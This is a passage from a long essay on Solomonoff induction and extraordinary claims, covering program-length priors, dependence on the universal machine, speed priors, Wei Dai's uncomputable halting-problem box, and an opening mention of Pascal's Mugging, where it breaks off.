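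A hypothesis can also leave something to chance, as "this coin is fair" does. A hypothesis H is a rule that gives a probability to every string of observations, and K(H) is the length of the shortest program that calculates those probabilities. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives H a prior of 2^−K(H). Averaging the probabilities that all hypotheses give x, with these priors as weights, yields M(x) to within a constant factor. The hypothesis class includes explanations that nobody has thought of yet, so the agent doesn't need a separate catch-all.

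### How much evidence a longer program needs

If one hypothesis has a program k bits longer than its rival's, its prior odds relative to that rival are 1 to 2^k, and it needs k bits of evidence to reach even odds. This version of the maxim is much more exact than the earlier ones because it specifies how much extra evidence a longer program requires.

For example, a friend claims that a hidden rule determines every toss of a coin, and the rule takes 20 more bits to write down than "the coin is fair". Every toss that agrees with the rule doubles its odds relative to the fair-coin hypothesis. Another friend waits for 20 tosses and then claims that the coin was bound to land in exactly that order. Her hypothesis has to include the 20 results, which also adds about 20 bits, and under it, all later tosses are fair.

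| Tosses | Odds on the hidden rule against a fair coin | Odds on the copied record against a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 million | 1 to 1 million |
| 10 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 30 | 1,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 40 | 1 million to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Storing a copy of the evidence in a theory's program can never raise the theory's probability by more than the extra length lowers it. This is why, on Hutter's account, it doesn't matter whether somebody thought of a theory before or after seeing the evidence. Astronomers knew about an irregularity in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, but the theory still deserves full credit because its program doesn't have to store the irregularity. By contrast, astronomers who kept the Earth at the centre of the universe had to add circles to their model to make it fit, and each addition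 would lengthen the program.

An agent also has good reason to demand more evidence for more complex hypotheses. We saw earlier that a false claim has at most a 1/k chance of getting evidence that favours it over the truth by k to 1. But an agent that considers every program has to consider infinitely many false claims, and some of them can get strong evidence by chance. For example, roughly one billion hypotheses each predict a different sequence of 30 coin tosses. After 30 tosses of a fair coin, one of them will have predicted every result, which gives it 30 bits of evidence over the true hypothesis that the coin is fair. An agent that required 20 bits of evidence for every hypothesis would accept it.

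Now suppose the agent requires K(H) + 10 bits of evidence for a hypothesis H over the truth before accepting H. The chance that a particular false hypothesis meets this threshold is at most 2^−K(H) × 2^−10. The sum of 2^−K(H) over all hypotheses is at most 1, so the chance that the agent accepts at least one false hypothesis is at most 2^−10, or about one in 1,000. No fixed threshold could give this protection.

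### What the theory guarantees

Suppose that a computable hypothesis H gives the true probabilities of everything the agent will observe. The agent's prior is a weighted sum over all hypotheses and H is one of its terms, so the sum can't be smaller than that term:

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(H) × P(x | H)

Mathematicians call this property *dominance*. It holds exactly for the weighted sum and up to a constant factor for the coin-flip version. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses it to limit how badly the agent can predict. For each outcome, a predictor's loss is one bit if it gave that outcome a probability of one half, two bits if it gave a quarter, and so on. Dominance implies that the agent's total loss never exceeds H's by more than K(H) bits, however long the sequence is.

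If H leaves nothing to chance, its own log loss is zero. With a K(H) of 20, the agent's total log loss is then at most 20 bits, so it can give the true outcome a probability of one half or less no more than 20 times. In Hutter's version of the bound, the probabilities that the agent gives to wrong outcomes add up to at most K(H) × ln 2, or about 14 in this case. For hypotheses that involve chance, a similar bound limits the total squared difference between the agent's probabilities and the true ones.

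If a true hypothesis takes k extra bits to describe, the agent can learn to predict as well as that hypothesis does from about k bits of evidence. The evidence has to distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals, so Mrs Stewart's guesses still could not make telepathy more probable than deception.

The bound limits how many errors the agent makes but not when it makes them. A world can behave in one way for a million days and then change, if its program contains an instruction to do so. The bound can also be far too loose. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine an agent that repeatedly sees the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors, although anyone who had seen the picture once would expect to see it again. They give another bound for future errors, which depends on how complex H is given the past observations. Once the agent has seen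 the picture, that bound is very small.

These promises assume that the true hypothesis is computable, and Sterkenburg says it is hard to evaluate whether nature satisfies this assumption. Part of the guarantee holds without it, since the agent predicts any sequence nearly as well as each computable prediction method does.

The guarantee doesn't show that short programs are more likely to be true, since dominance holds for any weights above zero. A simpler argument shows why every prior must eventually favour shorter programs. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1,000 programs can have a probability of one in 1,000 or more, and nearly all of the infinitely many longer programs must have less. A character in Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) objects that this would work for any way of counting complications. The objection seems right, so the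 argument supports some preference for simplicity but not the exact rate of one bit of evidence for each bit of program.

### Thor and Maxwell's equations

A claim that is short in English can need a long program. "Thor is angry" explains a flash of lightning in only three words because people already know what anger is. To simulate Thor, a programmer would have to write a mind that notices insults, gets angry and decides where to strike. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, are much easier to program, though few people can read them. A simulation can divide space into small cells and repeatedly update the fields in each cell from those in the cells around it, which takes a few dozen lines of code.

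Both programs also have to produce the same observations. Lightning obeys Maxwell's equations in detail, down to the radio noise it makes. A Thor program without the equations would fail to predict this, and one with them would be longer than the program for Maxwell's equations alone, because it would also need the code for Thor. To save bits, the program could instead simulate a universe in which a being like Thor evolves, but it would still need the laws of that universe, a way to pick him out, and a connection between his moods and our weather.

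Enough evidence could in principle make up for this added complexity. Suppose, for illustration, that the program for Thor is 10,000 bits longer than the one for physics alone. Suppose also that storms keep arriving on days when someone has insulted Thor, and that the Thor hypothesis gave each storm a 50% chance while weather forecasters gave it 1%. Each storm favors Thor by about 5.6 bits, so about 1,800 of them would make the two hypotheses equally probable. But if Thor strikes whenever he feels like it, his program can't predict storms any better than the forecasters can, and no number of storms will make up for its extra length.

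The length of a claim's shortest program also depends on what the agent already knows. Hutter allows for this by using K(H | y), the length of the shortest program for H that can take the agent's background knowledge y as an extra input. If the agent had no experience, the program for "Sam is angry" would have to describe an angry mind from scratch. An agent that has lived among people has already learned how anger works, so its program can be much shorter. A program for Thor could use the same knowledge, but would still have to describe a mind that has no brain and can move electric charge. This fits Truzzi's remark that what we find extraordinary depends on our experience.

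Nobody has written either program in full. In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, gjm says it is "pretty much unheard-of" for two rival explanations to exist as exact programs. Even if they did, one might be shorter only because somebody had spent more time shortening it. We would have to compare the shortest possible versions, and we can never be sure we have found them. Still, gjm thinks we should prefer an explanation when we have good reason to believe its program would be shorter. That seems reasonable for Thor, but in many real disputes, such as whether a comet struck North America, it is unclear which side would have the shorter program.

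### When a regularity breaks

The theory gives a surprisingly specific answer about exceptions. Suppose that the agent has seen n ones in a row. Hutter proves that the probability of a zero next is, up to a constant factor:

P(0 | n ones) ≈ 2^−K(n)

K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. "Print ones forever" is a very short program, but "print n ones and then a zero" also has to contain n. The exception therefore lengthens the program by K(n), the number of bits needed to specify where it happens.

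For most numbers around a million, K(n) is between about 20 and 29 bits if we ignore the constant. So after a million pieces of lead have fallen, the universal prior usually gives the next one a chance of floating between about one in a million and one in 400 million. Laplace's rule of succession gave one in a million, and adding an even chance of an exact law reduced this to one in a trillion. The universal prior therefore usually requires more evidence of floating lead than Laplace's rule does, but less than the version with an even chance of an exact law. Unlike Laplace's rule, it also lets the agent become nearly certain that there are no exceptions.

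The probability of an exception after n ones does not fall smoothly as n grows. Rathmanner and Hutter compare an exception after 1,000,000 ones with an exception after 982,093. The first number is easier to describe, so an exception is more probable there. If the first number took 12 bits to describe and the second took 24, the exception would be about 4,000 times as probable after 1,000,000 ones, though both probabilities would still be very small.

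Hutter admits that giving higher probabilities to exceptions at simple numbers looks odd and could encourage prophets, but he does not think it completely absurd. Programmers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, and some natural processes follow simple sequences, as when cells double in an early embryo. The total error bound also prevents the agent from giving high probabilities to exceptions at too many simple numbers. In practice we seldom know n exactly, since nobody has counted every sunrise, and averaging over the possible values smooths out the peaks in probability.

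The same reasoning applies when an exception depends on circumstances. An agent that has only seen water boil at sea level might be told that it boils at a lower temperature on high mountains. The program for this exception has to mention only height. The program for the claim that water boiled at 60°C in one particular kettle last Tuesday has to specify the kettle and the day. The agent should therefore find the mountain claim much less extraordinary, even though it describes far more exceptions.

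### Arbital's two marks

Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* gives two marks of an extraordinary claim: complexity or precise detail that the evidence does not yet support, and violation of deep, causal generalisations about how the universe behaves. It says that Solomonoff induction or some extension of it would ultimately ground both, but it lists them as rules of thumb and doesn't derive them.

Arbital's main example is the claim that adding a lot of carbon dioxide to the air will warm the Earth. Arbital counts this as ordinary because the claim only requires carbon dioxide to keep behaving as it always has. Scientific consensus doesn't affect whether the claim is ordinary, because consensus may be good evidence but is not part of the prior.

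Arbital gives two reasons to prioritize this physics over the 30°C limit on past summers in imaginary Freedonia. Molecules behave far more uniformly than summers do, and carbon dioxide is nearer the start of the causal chain, since a change in the gas can alter Freedonia's temperature but Freedonia's temperature can't change how the gas absorbs light.

Arbital considers "no warming" the more extraordinary prediction, because anyone who made it in advance would have to assume a new fact without evidence. If the temperature records showed no warming, we might suspect that plants had grown faster and absorbed the extra carbon dioxide. We would probably not conclude that we were wrong about infrared light.

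Unsupported complexity makes a claim extraordinary under the universal prior because every detail that a program has to store makes it longer, and longer programs get lower prior probability. But a program can produce far more detail than it stores. A short program can print a million digits of pi, and a theory with a few laws can predict a measurement to ten decimal places. The prior therefore penalises only the details that do not follow from something simpler. Arbital's wording could mislead a programmer into penalising a theory for making precise predictions, even though such predictions are how a theory gains evidence quickly.

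The universal prior treats claims that break some generalisations as extraordinary, but not all. A program that reproduces everything we have observed about carbon dioxide will contain the laws that govern how it absorbs light. Stopping those laws from applying to the Earth's atmosphere would take an extra instruction, which makes the program longer. Freedonia's 30°C limit is different if the temperatures already follow from the laws and the amount of gas in the air. The program doesn't store the limit as a rule, so it needs no extra instruction to break it. We can therefore define "deep" more exactly by saying that a generalisation is deep if the shortest programs have to store it, and shallow if it appears only in their output.

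Two parts of Arbital's advice do not follow from the universal prior. One is its preference for the start of the causal chain. The prior depends on program length, and the shortest program need not calculate causes before effects. The other is its suspicion of any violation of a deep law. Einstein's theory of gravity contradicts Newton's, but it replaces Newton's law with a different general law, not with a list of exceptions. Under the universal prior, such a theory loses probability only for the extra length of its program. A physicist who proposes a new law that fits all the old data may therefore need much less evidence than one who reports a single unexplained exception.

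The test about new facts can mislead an agent when a prediction could fail in many unlikely ways, because their probabilities add up. If ten independent effects could each cancel the warming, and each has a 10% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 65%. The agent should then expect no warming, even though each effect would be an unsupported assumption. Arbital partly allows for this by saying that we shouldn't be too surprised to find that nothing had happened. A claim can therefore be ordinary in Arbital's sense and still probably be false, so an agent needs the claim's probability as well as the two marks.

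### From sentences to programs

Solomonoff's prior assigns weights to programs that print observations, but the maxim is about claims people make in sentences. To find a claim's probability, the agent would have to take the programs that fit its observations so far, identify those in which the claim is true, and divide their total weight by the total weight of the whole set. No known procedure identifies the programs that make a given sentence true. This is a more serious problem than the difficulty of finding short programs, because unlimited computing power would not solve it.

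Rathmanner and Hutter show how the calculation works for one sentence, "all ravens are black". They assume that each observation is one of four symbols, which stand for a black raven, a non-black raven, a black object that is not a raven, and anything else. The sentence then stands for the set of all sequences in which the symbol for a non-black raven never appears. They show that if the observations come from any computable process that never produces a non-black raven, the agent's probability for the sentence approaches 1.

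Under Nicod's criterion, observing a black raven makes "all ravens are black" more probable. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) shows that Solomonoff induction does not always follow this rule. This isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose a region has a million birds, including either 100 ravens, all black, or 1,001 ravens, one of them white. A bird chosen at random is ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second case, so observing one makes it more probable that a white raven exists.

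The example works because somebody has already sorted the observations into ravens and other things. An agent with a camera would receive only a long string of bits, and its programmer would have to define which patterns count as a raven. That might be possible for ravens, but it is much harder for telepathy. Of the programs that print the record of Mrs Stewart's 9,410 hits, some presumably describe a world with telepathy and others a world with a dishonest experimenter, but none is labelled. Before the agent can compare the two explanations, someone has to define what a program must contain to count as describing telepathy.

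The agent can avoid some of this work by treating what people say as one more observation. When Sam phones to say that he is roasting a turkey, the agent only has to use the sounds it hears to predict what it will see if it goes to his house. It doesn't need to translate them into a set of programs. Programs that describe Sam's habits well, including his jokes, will better predict what it sees there and gain weight. With enough experience, the agent would learn an error model for Sam without anyone having to write one.

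This approach works only for claims that the agent will be able to check by observation. Two programs can print the same observations when one simulates a distant city full of people and the other leaves the city out. No future evidence will distinguish them, and the guarantees about prediction don't determine which one to believe. If a stranger tells the agent that its five dollars would save lives in that city, the agent has to know which programs contain the people, in addition to predicting its own observations.

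## How much depends on which universal prior the agent is given?

Solomonoff's prior assigns a claim a probability based on the length of its program, which depends on the machine that runs it. There are infinitely many universal machines, and each has its own version of the prior. A programmer has to choose one, and the choice can determine which claims the agent treats as extraordinary.

### A constant of a thousand bits

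Write K_V(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of the string x on machine V. Another universal machine, U, can run V's shortest program for x if it first reads an interpreter that makes it behave like V. If the interpreter is c bits long, then:

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

An interpreter for U gives a similar bound in the other direction. Changing the machine therefore changes the complexity of x by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This is the *invariance theorem*, the main argument for calling Kolmogorov complexity objective.

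The constant c matters a great deal because it appears in an exponent. If c is 1,000 bits, two agents' priors for the same claim can differ by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. By comparison, Jaynes's prior for telepathy, one in ten billion, corresponds to only 33 bits.

The constant can also be as large as we like. We can make Thor an ordinary claim by adding one rule to a normal universal machine. If a program begins with 1, the new machine skips that bit and runs the rest normally. If it begins with 0, the machine runs a built-in simulation of a world with Thor in it. The new machine is still universal, because it can run any old program with a 1 added to the front. In the earlier example, the program for Thor was 10,000 bits longer than the one for physics alone. On the new machine, the program for Thor is one bit long, so physics is the more complicated theory.

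Two universal priors can make opposite predictions even when a short program translates between their machines. Neth contrasts "natural" machines, on which an endless row of zeros is simple, with "gruesome" ones, on which some zeros followed by ones are simpler. Swapping 0s and 1s from the eleventh output bit onwards turns a natural machine into a gruesome one, and a few dozen bits of code would translate between the two. If, after ten zeros, the natural machine's prior gives another zero a probability of 95%, the gruesome machine's prior gives a one a probability of 95%.

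Sterkenburg explains why the invariance theorem does not stop a programmer who already knows which claims the agent will hear from choosing a machine that makes any of them ordinary. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. But if we start with one particular string and then choose the machines, we can make the difference as large as we like. The programmer should therefore at least settle on a machine before hearing the claims.

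It would be better to have a reason for preferring one machine. Wei Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether the free choice of machine makes complexity subjective. One commenter suggested averaging over all universal machines, but this needs a probability for each machine, and choosing those probabilities raises the same problem. Another observed that every language is biased because it makes some things easier to describe, such as minds in English or worlds of discrete cells in Turing machines.

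A third commenter was content to pick a machine that looks simple, such as Turing's own, and was confident that its prior would be within a few thousand bits of the "right" one. An error of that size may not matter to an agent that will observe billions of bits, but it leaves us unable to tell whether a claim needs 20 bits of evidence or 2,000.

### Does more data make the priors agree?

Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data come in. Neth calls this the convergence reply and accepts that it is correct for the exact priors. Since U can imitate V with c extra bits, U's prior gives every string at least 2^−c times the probability that V's prior gives it. The same holds with U and V swapped, though c may differ, so anything with positive probability under one prior has positive probability under the other. A theorem from 1962 then implies that,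 with probability 1 under either prior, the largest disagreement between the two agents about what will happen next shrinks towards zero.

The inequality also limits the harm from a bad choice of prior, because on any sequence an agent that uses U loses at most c bits more than an agent that uses V. A loss of 1,000 bits may seem small, since a camera delivers that many in a tiny fraction of a second.

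But the data have to distinguish the hypotheses the agents disagree about. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about this. In one version, an emerald is grue if it looks green until a certain date and blue from then on. Suppose one agent's prior favours "all emeralds are green" by 1,000 to 1 and another's favours "all emeralds are grue" by the same margin. Every emerald they see before the date fits both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a million emeralds leave both agents' odds unchanged. The first emerald they see after the date shows which hypothesis is wrong, but too late to help them predict its colour.

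The maxim often applies to claims that fit all the agent's data so far, such as a stranger's claim that the laws of nature will change on Friday. Long-run convergence doesn't help an agent that has to judge this claim before Friday.

### Why no program can compute the prior

So far these agents have used the exact priors, which no program can do. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how uncomputable these priors are. A computer can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−L to a total whenever a program of L bits finishes printing x. The total rises towards M(x) and never exceeds it. But some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, so the computer can never determine how much further the total will rise.

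Predictions are worse, because each is a ratio of two such totals and can move in either direction. Suppose that after an hour the computer has found programs with a total weight of 2^−20 for a zero next and 2^−23 for a one, so the estimated probability of a one is about 11%. A minute later, a slow program of 15 bits finishes and prints a one, and the estimate rises to 97%. Another program could reverse this later. The estimate eventually approaches the right value, but the computer can't determine when it is close.

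No cleverer method could compute the prior's predictions exactly. Suppose some program could. We could then use it to generate a sequence by always choosing the bit with the lower predicted probability, or either bit if the two are equal. Each chosen bit would have a predicted probability of at most one half, so the prior would give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^−t. But this procedure is itself a program for the sequence. If it is 300 bits long, the prior must give the first t bits a probability of at least 2^−300, however large t is. The two bounds contradict each other at t = 301, so no program can compute the predictions exactly.

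The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. The argument applies to every prediction method a computer can carry out. For each such method, there is a computable sequence on which it never does better than guessing, however much of the sequence it sees.

### Neth's dilemma

The usual approach is to approximate Solomonoff's prior. A program can stop looking for shorter descriptions after a fixed time and use the shortest it has found. As the time limit grows, the result approaches the prior.

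Neth objects that this answer undermines the convergence reply. A usable approximation is a computable prior, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The convergence theorem then no longer applies, because it requires each prior to give positive probability to whatever the other does.

Two agents with very simple priors can move towards complete disagreement even when they see the same data. Suppose the first agent treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, while the second gives a probability of one half to a fair coin and one half to "every bit is 0". After 20 zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of 50%, while the second favours endless zeros by about a million to one. As more zeros arrive, the second agent's probability that every bit is 0 approaches 1, but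 the first agent's stays at exactly zero. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that this can happen with priors of this kind.

Sterkenburg observes that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and time limit. This answers a defender who says that nobody would count the first agent as one. A stricter definition could force all acceptable approximations to agree, but they would then all rule out some computable sequences in advance, which Solomonoff designed his method to avoid.

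Neth also considers an agent that holds the exact prior and uses approximations only to calculate and report its probabilities. He doubts that this is possible, because it seems that physical agents can represent and act on only computable priors. I think he is right about agents we could build. A program's prior is whatever its code produces, and adding a comment that describes it as an approximation of Solomonoff's prior would not change the program's behaviour.

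The dilemma shows that a programmer can't use guaranteed convergence to justify a careless choice of machine. Sensible approximations won't necessarily disagree, though. Two programs that use ordinary languages and generous time limits might give similar answers about lotteries, neutrinos and almost everything else.

### Is there a universal prior at all?

Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. Such a method would have to be computable and eventually learn every computable pattern, and Putnam's argument shows that no method can meet both conditions.

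Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin tried to get round Putnam's argument by widening the class of permitted methods. If the class includes every prior that a computer can approximate from below, then a weighted sum of all its members is also a member. But the sum's predictions are ratios, and a computer can't approximate them from below. So the method fails even this weaker test of computability when it is used for prediction, which is its purpose. If the test is weakened again, Putnam's argument applies again, and the same is true of every further weakening.

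Defenders can answer that Solomonoff induction is still an ideal. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for induction, and we often accept ideals that nobody can fully reach. They could also call it the best available compromise, since it learns every computable pattern and is only slightly beyond what a computer can do.

Sterkenburg replies that the compromise meets neither condition exactly, and that the ideal offers very little guidance. We can't use it to decide which of its infinitely many versions to approximate, or to tell which approximation will do better in the near future. Every approximation also loses the ability to learn all computable patterns, which is what made the ideal attractive. The only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather programmers think hard about which assumptions they are building in and when those assumptions suit the data.

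The rule "one extra bit of evidence for each extra bit of program" is therefore exact only once somebody has chosen the language in which programs are written. That choice is an assumption about what the world is like. A programmer can defend a language that gives physical laws short descriptions and gods long ones on the grounds that it has served us well. But that defence relies on what we have already learned about the world, and the universal prior was supposed to be where learning starts.

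### Charging for time

A programmer also has to decide whether a program's length is the right thing to measure. Solomonoff's prior ignores how long a program takes to run. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that it gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and he proposed a prior that penalises running time as well.

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, an earlier paper of his, gives the definition. A master program runs all other programs in phases, each about twice as long as the one before, and phase i gets a weight of 2^−i. A program of L bits that needs t steps first prints its output in about phase L + log₂ t, and within that phase it counts for 2^−L. Multiplying the two weights gives:

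weight of a program ≈ 2^−2L / t

Each doubling of the running time therefore halves the program's weight. Each extra bit of length quarters it, because the bit both delays the program and reduces its share of the phase. A simpler rule would halve the weight in both cases, making it 2^−L / t.

Take the claim that the stars are real. Suppose one program simulates the whole visible universe, with about 10²² stars, while another simulates only the solar system and the starlight that reaches it. Both output the same observations. Suppose, for illustration, that the second program needs 50 more bits of code but runs 10²² times faster.

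| Prior | Weight of a program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's | 2^−L | A quadrillion to 1 for real stars |
| Length and time, each charged once | 2^−L / t | 9 million to 1 for a painted sky |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2^−2L / t | 130 million to 1 for real stars |

Under the second rule, the existence of distant stars is an extraordinary claim. Under Schmidhuber's own version, distant stars are more probable than a painted sky here only because each bit of code counts double. If the painted sky needed 30 extra bits, it would be more probable under that version too. As with the distant city, no observation could correct either conclusion.

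In other cases a speed prior makes different predictions. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber applies it to physics by assuming that some deterministic program computes our universe and that the speed prior sets the probability of each candidate program. Any physical claim that would take a lot of computation to simulate then becomes improbable. For example, simulating a quantum computer with 300 quantum bits on an ordinary computer by the general method requires keeping track of up to 2^300 numbers. If no faster method exists, the claim that such a machine works as designed starts with a penalty of about 300 bits. Solomonoff's prior adds no penalty for this computation, because the equations are short.

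An agent can at least calculate a speed prior. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) proposes a variant that learns to predict any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate reasonably fast. The paper proves that a program can compute this variant in doubly exponential time, but not in polynomial time. For ten bits of data, 2^(2^10) steps is already more than 10^308, so the variant is computable only in theory. Because it is computable, Putnam's argument also applies to it, and there is some computable sequence that it never learns. That sequence is very slow to compute, because each bit requires first computing the speed prior's prediction.

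### The aliens' black box

The speed prior makes some claims require more evidence, but no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Dai's example of a claim with zero probability is that a device solves the *halting problem*, which is to tell whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can answer this correctly for every program.

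Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that aliens contact Earth, say that some laws of physics are not computable, and sell black boxes that solve the halting problem at one question per hour. They provide a free sample, which nobody may open. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. But an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses a universal prior over computable worlds. It therefore announces that such a box has zero probability of existing and that the sample must have given the right answers by chance.

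Dai thinks this shows that the prior does not fully capture what we mean by learning from experience. We would find the aliens' claim very hard to believe, but we wouldn't say that no evidence could support it. In Kipping and Wright's terms, the AI is dogmatic.

But even under its own prior, Dai's AI is wrong to attribute the box's correct answers to chance. If guessing would be right half the time, each correct answer is one bit of evidence against chance. After 19 days of correct hourly answers, that evidence would be stronger than it was for Mrs Stewart after 37,100 guesses. Jaynes responded to her results by looking for trickery, and the AI would similarly consider it, because its prior includes programs that simulate a box that cheats.

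### What the box could be instead

A box could cheat by running each program for an enormous number of steps and answering "never stops" if it is still going. Scientists can check the answer "stops" by running the program until it stops, if they have time, but they can check "never stops" only when they can prove it. A box with much more computing power than the scientists could therefore pass all their tests without solving the halting problem.

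They can catch any particular cheat if they know its program and can run it. Suppose they suspect cheat C. They write a program that runs C to predict whether this very program will stop, and then does the opposite of C's prediction. If the box is C, its answer about that program will be wrong. But they would have to run C to get its prediction, so they can't catch a cheat that uses more computing power than they have. There are also infinitely many cheats to try.

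A person who gives the aliens' claim a small positive prior therefore faces the same limit as the person who hoped to prove telepathy with more card guesses. The probability they give the claim cannot rise above p/(p + d), where p is the prior for a genuine box and d is the prior for an undetectable cheat.

Dai's best answer is that cheats become more far-fetched as the tests get harder, until it would be easier to build a genuine box. Whether this is right depends on the prior. "Run each program for 2^(2^1000) steps" is a very short instruction, so under Solomonoff's prior an extremely powerful cheat is hardly less probable than a weak one. A speed prior would penalize the running time by about 2^1000 bits. An agent with that prior would be much more surprised by the box's success, but it still could not accept the aliens' explanation.

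### Does the agent need to believe in the box?

Dai (2009) raised the problem again in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff's prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, not to assume that the universe is computable. If a person's reasoning about uncomputable physics is itself a computation, the prior already includes that reasoning as one of its programs.

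A commenter on Dai's list of open problems applied this to the box. Someone who trusts the box would expect a program never to stop if that is the box's answer, and would otherwise give it a small chance of stopping at each step. This strategy is computable, with the box's answers as part of the data. If adding it to the agent's account of the world takes 200 bits, the agent loses at most 200 bits more than a person who trusted the box from the start. If each question would otherwise have been a coin toss, that is the loss from 200 questions, or about eight days of asking one an hour. The AI in Dai's story should therefore expect the boxes to keep giving answers that check out, and it has no reason to stop people from buying them.

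Dai agreed that a person whose mind is computable could not beat Solomonoff's prior at prediction by believing in uncomputable physics. But he thought the belief might still lead to better decisions, and he gave two examples.

In one thought experiment, a being with uncomputable powers works out what the Solomonoff agent will guess next and always produces the opposite bit. The agent never guesses right, so even a rule as simple as "always guess 0" gets infinitely more guesses right. Yudkowsky answered that we should score probabilities instead of guesses. The agent's probabilities would approach 50%, so its total score would be only finitely many bits worse than that of someone who treated the sequence as coin tosses. If the rule "always guess 0" gives 0 a probability of 100% each time, it loses infinitely many bits at its first mistake.

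Dai's second example, which doesn't need an opponent, uses the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a program of size n can take and still stop, and it grows faster than any computable function. The example's sequence has BB(1) ones, a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, and so on. In each round a player can bet on 0, which pays 1 if the next bit is 0, or on 1, which always pays 2^−100. A person can prove that always betting on 1 is better in the long run, because the gaps between zeros become so long that the small payments add up to far more than 1. The Solomonoff agent gives too high a probability to zeros at simple positions, such as twice the length of the last run, so it bets on 0 there and usually misses the small payment. Over an endless game, its total loss grows without limit.

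The example seems correct, but each mistake loses the agent less than 10^−30 of the prize for a zero. An agent that made a million such mistakes every second for the age of the universe would lose less than a millionth of one prize. So Dai has found a gap in the guarantee, but it shouldn't worry anyone who has to build an agent.

### A bigger box for every prior

Dai found in his original post that giving the agent a larger hypothesis class doesn't solve the problem, because the same problem arises with the larger class.

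| What the prior covers | A claim it gives zero probability |
|---|---|
| Everything an ordinary computer can produce | A box solves the halting problem for ordinary computers |
| Everything a computer can produce with the help of such a box | A box solves the halting problem for those computers |
| Everything that the language of set theory can describe | A box can tell whether any statement of set theory is true |

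The last row was Dai's own earlier proposal. Set theory can describe many things that no computer can produce, so he replaced programs with descriptions in that language and gave shorter descriptions more weight. But the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, we could write a sentence in it meaning "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. A finite description of the aliens' new box in set theory would provide such a definition, because a sentence would be true exactly when the box output "yes" for it. The box therefore has no such description, and the prior gives it no weight.

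Dai's 2009 post uses a variant of Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that cannot be named in fewer than a given number of words. For any prior P, let x be the smallest whole number to which P gives a probability below some tiny amount, such as one in 10^100. That is a short description of x, so a prior that favours things with short descriptions should give x a higher probability than that, but by definition P does not. Commenters objected that the description has to include P, which may be long, and that it doesn't let a computer find x if P is not computable. These objections answer the argument for Solomonoff's prior, which is guaranteed to give weight only to things that a computer can produce, but not for a prior meant to cover everything we can describe.

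Another commenter objected that a box that correctly answers every question about the universe is inconceivable, because the box is part of the universe and we could ask it whether it will answer "no" to this very question. Dai replied that his box only has to decide whether the sentences of one formal language are true. Describing the universe would require a richer language, and he saw no inconsistency in that. He wants either a method that gives every such box a positive probability or a good reason for giving it zero, and he says we have neither.

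An agent could instead bring back the catch-all hypothesis, which the universal prior seemed to make unnecessary. The agent would then give the box a small probability instead of treating it as impossible. But if the catch-all's predictions come from trusting the box, they are no better than those of the hypothesis that the box is a good enough cheat, so further tests could not raise that probability very far.

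### Beliefs that make no difference to predictions

For many purposes, it therefore doesn't matter whether the agent believes the box is genuine, as long as it predicts what the box will do. Suppose engineers ask the box whether the software that controls a dam will ever reach a certain fault, and the answer is no. If the box is genuine, the fault will never happen. If the box is a cheat that checked only the first 10^100 steps, the fault still won't happen while the dam exists, so the engineers should do the same thing in either case.

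The difference matters more if the AI has to explain its conclusions. A physicist who asked whether the laws of nature are computable would get a confident "yes" from Dai's AI, however many boxes the aliens had sold, and might give up a promising line of research. The AI's predictions would not help the physicist settle the question, because they would be the same whichever answer was true.

The choice of prior also matters if the agent cares about things it will never observe. Suppose it wants to help people wherever they are, and it can send a signal that would save a civilisation near a distant star but never bring a reply. Under Solomonoff's prior, in the earlier illustration, the star is almost certainly real and the signal may be worth sending. Under the rule that applies one penalty for length and one for time, the star is almost certainly paint and there is nobody to save. Only the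 agent using Solomonoff's prior would send the signal, although both agents would agree about everything they will ever see through a telescope.

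## What happens when a claim promises enormous stakes?

If an agent cares about people it will never see, anyone can try to manipulate it by threatening a large enough number of them. In the simplest case, described in *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an astronomical number of people unless he gets five dollars. Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay, but he worried about a machine that assigns probabilities by Solomonoff's method and multiplies them by the stakes, because nothing in its code would let it recognize the answer as absurd.

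### Promises that grow faster than the prior shrinks

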